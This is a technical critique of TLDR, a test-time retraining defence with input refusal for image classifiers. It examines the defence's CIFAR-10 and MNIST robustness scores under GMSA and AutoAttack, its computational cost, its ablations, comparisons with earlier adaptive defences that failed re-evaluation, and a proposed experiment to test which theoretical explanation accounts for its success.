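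TLDR with the larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 while refusing 11.1% of inputs, and 57.9% on CIFAR-100 while refusing 17.1%. The best fixed networks in Palumbo and colleagues' comparison used a bigger architecture and scored 71.1% and 42.7% under AutoAttack. The best fixed CIFAR-10 network has since reached 75.28%, which reduces TLDR's lead on that dataset from 10.5 points to 6.3.

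TLDR gets credit for refusing altered images and a fixed network can't, but the published figures limit how much this could raise TLDR's score. Even if every refusal on CIFAR-10 was of an altered image and so counted as a success, the WideResNet version labelled 81.6 − 11.1 = 70.5% of the images correctly. A fixed network with the same architecture labelled 67.3% correctly. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures are 40.8% and 38.8%. So against this attack, TLDR labels slightly more images correctly than a good fixed network of its size, even with no credit for refusals. An attacker trying to cause refusals would choose different changes, though, and might lower these figures.

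For adversarial training with refusals, the same subtraction guarantees only 25.0% correct labels on CIFAR-10. For TLDR with ResNet-20 it guarantees 53.1%.

The refusal rate on MNIST is uncertain because the paper gives 12.6% in its main comparison but 58.8% in an appendix table for the same defence, with nearly the same robust accuracy. TLDR labelled at least 84.6% of the digits correctly if the first figure is right, but possibly as few as 37.9% if the second is.

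Palumbo and colleagues also tested changes measured by Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 128/255, TLDR scored 84.5% and refused only 0.7% of inputs. TADV scored 81.3%, adversarial training with refusals 75.4% and plain adversarial training 44.5%. The gap between TADV and plain adversarial training is hard to explain, because TADV is also adversarial training, only with a network the attacker hasn't seen. Either the attack on TADV transferred very poorly to the new network, or the plain version was badly trained. On MNIST, with a budget of 5, TLDR scored 93.3%, slightly more than the 92.1% for adversarial training with refusals.

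### Cost

Training TLDR takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, because each step may also involve attacking a set of test images. Repeating the whole process for every batch adds even more computation.

On CIFAR-10, each training image needs about a dozen passes through the network in each of the 40 rounds of training, ten to attack it and two to learn from the clean and attacked versions. That is 24 million passes for 50,000 images. For a batch of 10,000 test images, this works out to 2,400 passes per test image before counting the test penalty, while a fixed network needs one. Palumbo and colleagues recommend batches about as large as the training set, which reduces the number of passes per test image, and rule out uses that need a quick answer. The defence might be fast enough to sort an archive of photographs overnight, but it is too slow to read road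 signs from a moving car.

Small batches also make TLDR less reliable. Palumbo and colleagues trained it on the full MNIST training set with test batches of different sizes, ten times for each size, and estimated the error that only one run in a hundred would exceed. This error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the batch size, so halving it takes a batch four times as large. When they shrank the training set along with the batch, the error followed the inverse cube root more closely, so halving it would take eight times as many training and test images.

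Testing takes even more computation, because ten rounds of GMSA require ten complete training runs before the defence trains its own network. This makes the work harder for attackers and for anyone who wants to check the published scores.

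## Which parts of the defence account for its success

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, TLDR can refuse to answer, trains a new network after the attacker has submitted the batch, and penalises labels that change near the test inputs. Only the penalty uses the test inputs in training, so it is the part closest to the learner in the intermediate-perturbation theorem. Palumbo and colleagues switched the refusals and the penalty on and off separately, which gives a rough idea of how much each adds.

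| Network | May refuse | Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | AutoAttack | 44.8% | 89.7% |
| Fixed | yes | PGD, adapted | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| Retrained, no penalty | no | GMSA | 51.6% | 93.5% |
| Retrained, with penalty | no | GMSA | 51.6% | 90.0% |
| Retrained, no penalty | yes | GMSA, adapted | 72.5% | 97.5% |
| Retrained, with penalty | yes | GMSA, adapted | 73.9% | 96.7% |

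The CIFAR-10 scores are for ResNet-20. Each score for a retrained network is the lower of its scores against two versions of GMSA. One version raises the average loss over all the networks the attacker has simulated, and the other concentrates on the one that is hardest to fool.

### Splitting the score

On CIFAR-10, the full defence scores 29.1 points more than a fixed network that always answers. If we add the parts one at a time, refusals contribute 18.6 points, retraining 9.1 and the penalty 1.4. The penalty has no effect without refusals. If we add retraining before refusals, retraining contributes 6.8 points and refusals 20.9.

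This split is only approximate because the attacks differ between rows. The attacker can see the exact weights of a fixed network but has to use stand-ins for a retrained one, so some of the gain from retraining may come from the weaker attack. The score of 63.4% is also doubtful, since a fixed network with refusals scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper. With that figure, refusals would add one point to a fixed network, and retraining would add 26.7 points. The comparison among retrained networks is more reliable, because every row uses some form of GMSA. There, refusals add 20.9 points without the penalty and 22.3 with it.

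The penalty's 1.4-point gain could be noise. Palumbo and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, and the gain is 1.9 points under one version of the attack and 0.6 under the other. Without refusals, the penalty appeared to add 4.5 points under the version that targets the hardest network, but this gain disappeared under the other, stronger version.

On MNIST the penalty lowers the score by 3.5 points without refusals and by 0.8 with them. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that knowing the test inputs is less useful here because digits are easy to classify robustly. That could explain why the penalty doesn't help, but not why it lowers the score. It may do so because it also reinforces the network's own mistakes on altered digits.

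How much refusals contribute to the defence's success depends on how much a refusal counts relative to a correct label. Refusing an input can't correct its label, so if only correct labels count, nearly all of the measured improvement comes from retraining. The retrained CIFAR-10 network without the penalty refused 17.9% of inputs, so it labelled at least 54.6% correctly, compared with 44.8% for the fixed network that always answers.

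In the MNIST ablation, the full defence refused 79.6% of the digits under the other version of GMSA, so it may have labelled fewer than a fifth of them correctly. This is a third refusal rate for the full defence, in addition to the conflicting 12.6% and 58.8%.

### What each explanation predicts

If robustness at the intermediate perturbation explains the defence's success, the trained network should label most of the intermediate points correctly, and its label should stay constant within ε/3 of them. Training on the test inputs should also help, because the theorem's learner ensures that robustness by training on them. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how often the network is robust at the intermediate points, but in their ablation, training on the test inputs hardly helps.

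The refusal rates also count against this explanation. The penalty should remove label changes near the test inputs, and the defence refuses an input when it finds such a change, so a penalty that worked well should reduce refusals. Instead, refusals rose in all four comparisons:

| Dataset | Version of GMSA | Refused without the penalty | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average loss | 17.9% | 19.5% |
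| CIFAR-10 | hardest network | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| MNIST | average loss | 64.6% | 79.6% |
| MNIST | hardest network | 20.2% | 58.8% |

The attacker submits different images to each defence, so this is not a clean measurement of what the penalty does to a network.

Some further evidence suggests that the test inputs add little. On CIFAR-10, the retraining that Chen and colleagues tested, which ignores the test images, did about as well as their more complicated 2021 method, which trains on them, although the settings differed. Test inputs can help on some problems, however. In 2021, Chen and colleagues constructed problems on which any fixed classifier has an error of at least a third, while a learner that sees the test batch can make very few errors.

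Ordinary adversarial training may well already make the network robust at the intermediate points, which are at most ε/3 from the clean inputs. This could support the intermediate-perturbation explanation, but it would also mean that the defence doesn't need to train on the test inputs, and the simpler half-budget argument might explain its success just as well.

If the half-budget explanation is right, a network with refusals should score about as well at 8/255 as the same kind of network scores at 4/255 when it always answers. In all three of the paper's comparisons for fixed networks, the two scores are within a tenth of a point of each other. An experiment on MNIST also supports this explanation. Palumbo and colleagues varied the budget, training for each one and refusing within half of it. At a budget of 0.6, the retrained defence with refusals kept 96.2% of the robust accuracy it had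 at 0.3 without refusals. No defence that always answers could keep such a score at 0.6 against every attack.

The full defence scores 73.9% on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points more than a fixed ResNet-20 scores at half the budget. A fixed network's robustness at half the budget therefore can't fully explain the defence's success. Most of the difference probably comes from the attacker not knowing which network it faces.

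The half-budget argument also applies to a network that the attacker hasn't seen, provided that training ignores the test batch. Suppose the network refuses every input within ε/2 of its decision boundary, but accepts an altered image and mislabels it. It must give the same wrong label to the point halfway back to the original image. So if the attacker halves every change in the batch and the network can't refuse any input, it mislabels at least as many altered images as it accepted and mislabelled before.

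The score to compare with 72.5% is therefore that of a retrained network that always answers, under GMSA at 4/255. Palumbo and colleagues don't report it. If it is close to 72%, half-budget robustness and an unseen network together explain nearly all of the defence's success. (TLDR refuses only within 2/255, for which the argument requires robustness at 6/255, so a clean comparison would use a rejection radius of 4/255.)

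The gain from retraining depends on keeping the random numbers secret. Without the penalty, an attacker who knew them could reproduce the network exactly and attack it like any fixed network. An attacker who doesn't know them can still simulate more than ten networks and look for changes that fool nearly all of them. It is not known whether such changes exist for most images. The 2026 theorems about voting rely on a similar effect, since they show that classifiers trained on different samples rarely share weak spots.

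### The guarantee and the observed error

When no classifier is perfect, the intermediate-perturbation bound approaches 2 · OPT(2ε/3) as the data grows. We can't measure OPT directly, but a trained network gives an upper limit on it, because the best classifier in the class does at least as well as any that training finds. In the half-budget comparison, ResNet-20 without refusals had a robust error of 43.6% at 4/255 and 52.2% at 8/255. Its error at 2ε/3, about 5.3/255, should be in between. Doubling these figures gives 87% to 104%, whereas the full defence made errors on 26.1% of inputs.

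The bound may still be useful despite this gap, because OPT(2ε/3) could be far lower than any error that training has reached. If it is below 13%, twice its value is below the observed error. Yang and colleagues trained large networks on the test images as well as the training images, and showed that a network can be much more robust on a given set of images than ordinary training makes it. The measured errors are not strict upper limits on OPT, because the attacks may have missed some mistakes.

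But the bound doesn't explain the score in either case. If OPT(2ε/3) is close to the error of trained networks, the bound allows far more errors than the defence made. If OPT(2ε/3) is much lower, the bound doesn't apply to TLDR's network, which may be far from the best in its class at the intermediate points. The bound's term for limited data is also likely to exceed one, as in the bounds for fixed classifiers.

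Tramèr's result avoids these problems because it does not involve OPT or the size of the training set, and experimenters can estimate both of the error rates it relates.

### Earlier defences that failed

Defences that adapt at test time have a poor record, which is a reason to doubt the part of TLDR's score that comes from retraining. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust each input, or the network itself, before classification. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four made an already robust network weaker. The table shows five of the nine, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

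| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image until altered views of it give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image to make the network more confident | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Changes the image until a second network judges it to be clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
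| Adds a layer designed to cancel small disturbances | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

Some of the scores were inflated because the developers wrongly ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and passed the resulting images to the defence. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so with a robust network most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. The last defence in the table scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's images, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the attack's best attempts, including those that had failed on the underlying network.

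Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested DENT on seven robust networks. DENT appeared to add 21 to 27 points under AutoAttack, but under their own attacks its effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. In their 2021 experiments, an extended version of RMC fell from 81.5% to 23.5% under GMSA.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a defence that holds up against attacks prepared on another network. The paper limits its claims to such attacks and describes defending against attackers who know the defence as an open challenge.

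TLDR has two advantages over most of these defences. Its headline score was measured against an attack designed for it, and the largest part of its gain comes from refusals, which are supported by a proof. A stronger attack could reduce that part if the network is less robust at half the budget than it seems, or if the attacker can hide label changes from the defence's PGD search. No such proof supports the gain from retraining. If a better attack removed that gain entirely, the defence would do about as well as a fixed network with refusals.

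Croce and colleagues also suggest measuring how much a defence owes to randomness by fixing its random numbers and attacking it again. When they did this for one of the nine defences, its score fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. Doing the same for TLDR with the penalty would show whether training on the batch makes the network harder to attack even when the attacker can simulate the training exactly.

### How far to trust the attack and the comparison

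The binarization test, introduced in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), gives some evidence of whether an attack is too weak. For each image, the tester replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one to separate points well inside the attacker's ball from a point on its edge. The attack then has to find that edge point or another like it. If the defence can refuse inputs, the tester uses an edge point that the defence accepts. An inverted version of the test uses an edge point that the defence refuses, to check that the attack takes refusals into account.

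Zimmermann and colleagues examined thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed the test. One attack found a successful change only 4% of the time. After the researchers fixed a bug in the attack and gave it more steps, the defence's robust accuracy fell from about 60% to at most 1%.

Palumbo and colleagues' attack did much better than that. On MNIST it narrowly missed the pass mark at two of three settings, but each setting had only 512 trials, so chance could easily change a score by a point. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.8% at one setting of the inverted test, below the pass mark. The high success rate of random guessing on CIFAR-10 is a bigger concern, because Zimmermann and colleagues report that a flawed evaluation passed their test when guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

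Palumbo and colleagues accept that a slightly stronger attack may exist, but see no sign that their evaluation is seriously unreliable. Their judgement seems fair for a fixed network that can refuse inputs. However, they didn't test how well the attack works once the network is retrained, which is where earlier defences of this kind failed.

They also defend comparing scores across settings, arguing that each setting's definition of an error includes its drawbacks as well as its advantages. For TLDR, though, a refusal counts as an error only when the attacker leaves the image alone, so the score puts little weight on refusals if the attacker alters most of the batch. Reporting the shares of correct labels, wrong labels and refusals separately for altered and unaltered images would let readers decide how heavily to penalise a refusal.

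### A direct test of the intuition

Researchers could test the intuition directly by measuring how robust the network is along the line from each clean image x to its attacked version z:

1. Attack the batch with the adapted GMSA, train the defence on the result, and keep x, z and the true label y for every altered image.
2. Take several points q = x + t(z − x) along the line, with t equal to 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.
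3. At each point, check that the network answers y, and use PGD to look for a different label within ε/3.
4. For each t, record the share of images that pass both checks.

The paper does not report the share of images that pass at t = 1/3. By the theorem's argument, a network with a rejection radius of ε/3 makes no error on those images. If about 74% of images pass, robustness at the intermediate perturbation could account for the whole score. If only 50% do, the defence must be handling many of the others another way, probably by refusing them. PGD can miss label changes, so a share measured with it would be an upper limit on the true share.

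A higher share near the clean image wouldn't by itself confirm the intuition, because almost any adversarially trained network should show the same pattern. The experimenters would need to repeat the measurement on a network retrained without the penalty and on a fixed one. If all three curves look alike, training on the test inputs hasn't changed robustness at the intermediate points.

Researchers could also check whether each network is correct everywhere within ε/2 of the clean image. The half-budget argument covers every image that passes this check. But it requires robustness in all directions, while the intermediate-perturbation argument requires it only around one point on the attacker's path. Some images may therefore pass at t = 1/3 but fail within ε/2 of the clean image. If the defence handles many such images correctly, the intermediate-perturbation argument explains successes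 that the half-budget argument can't.

The test would add little computation to an evaluation of the defence, which already produces the clean images, the attacked images and the trained network. With 10,000 images, five points on each line and 100 steps of PGD at each point, it would take about five million passes through the network, far fewer than a training run takes.
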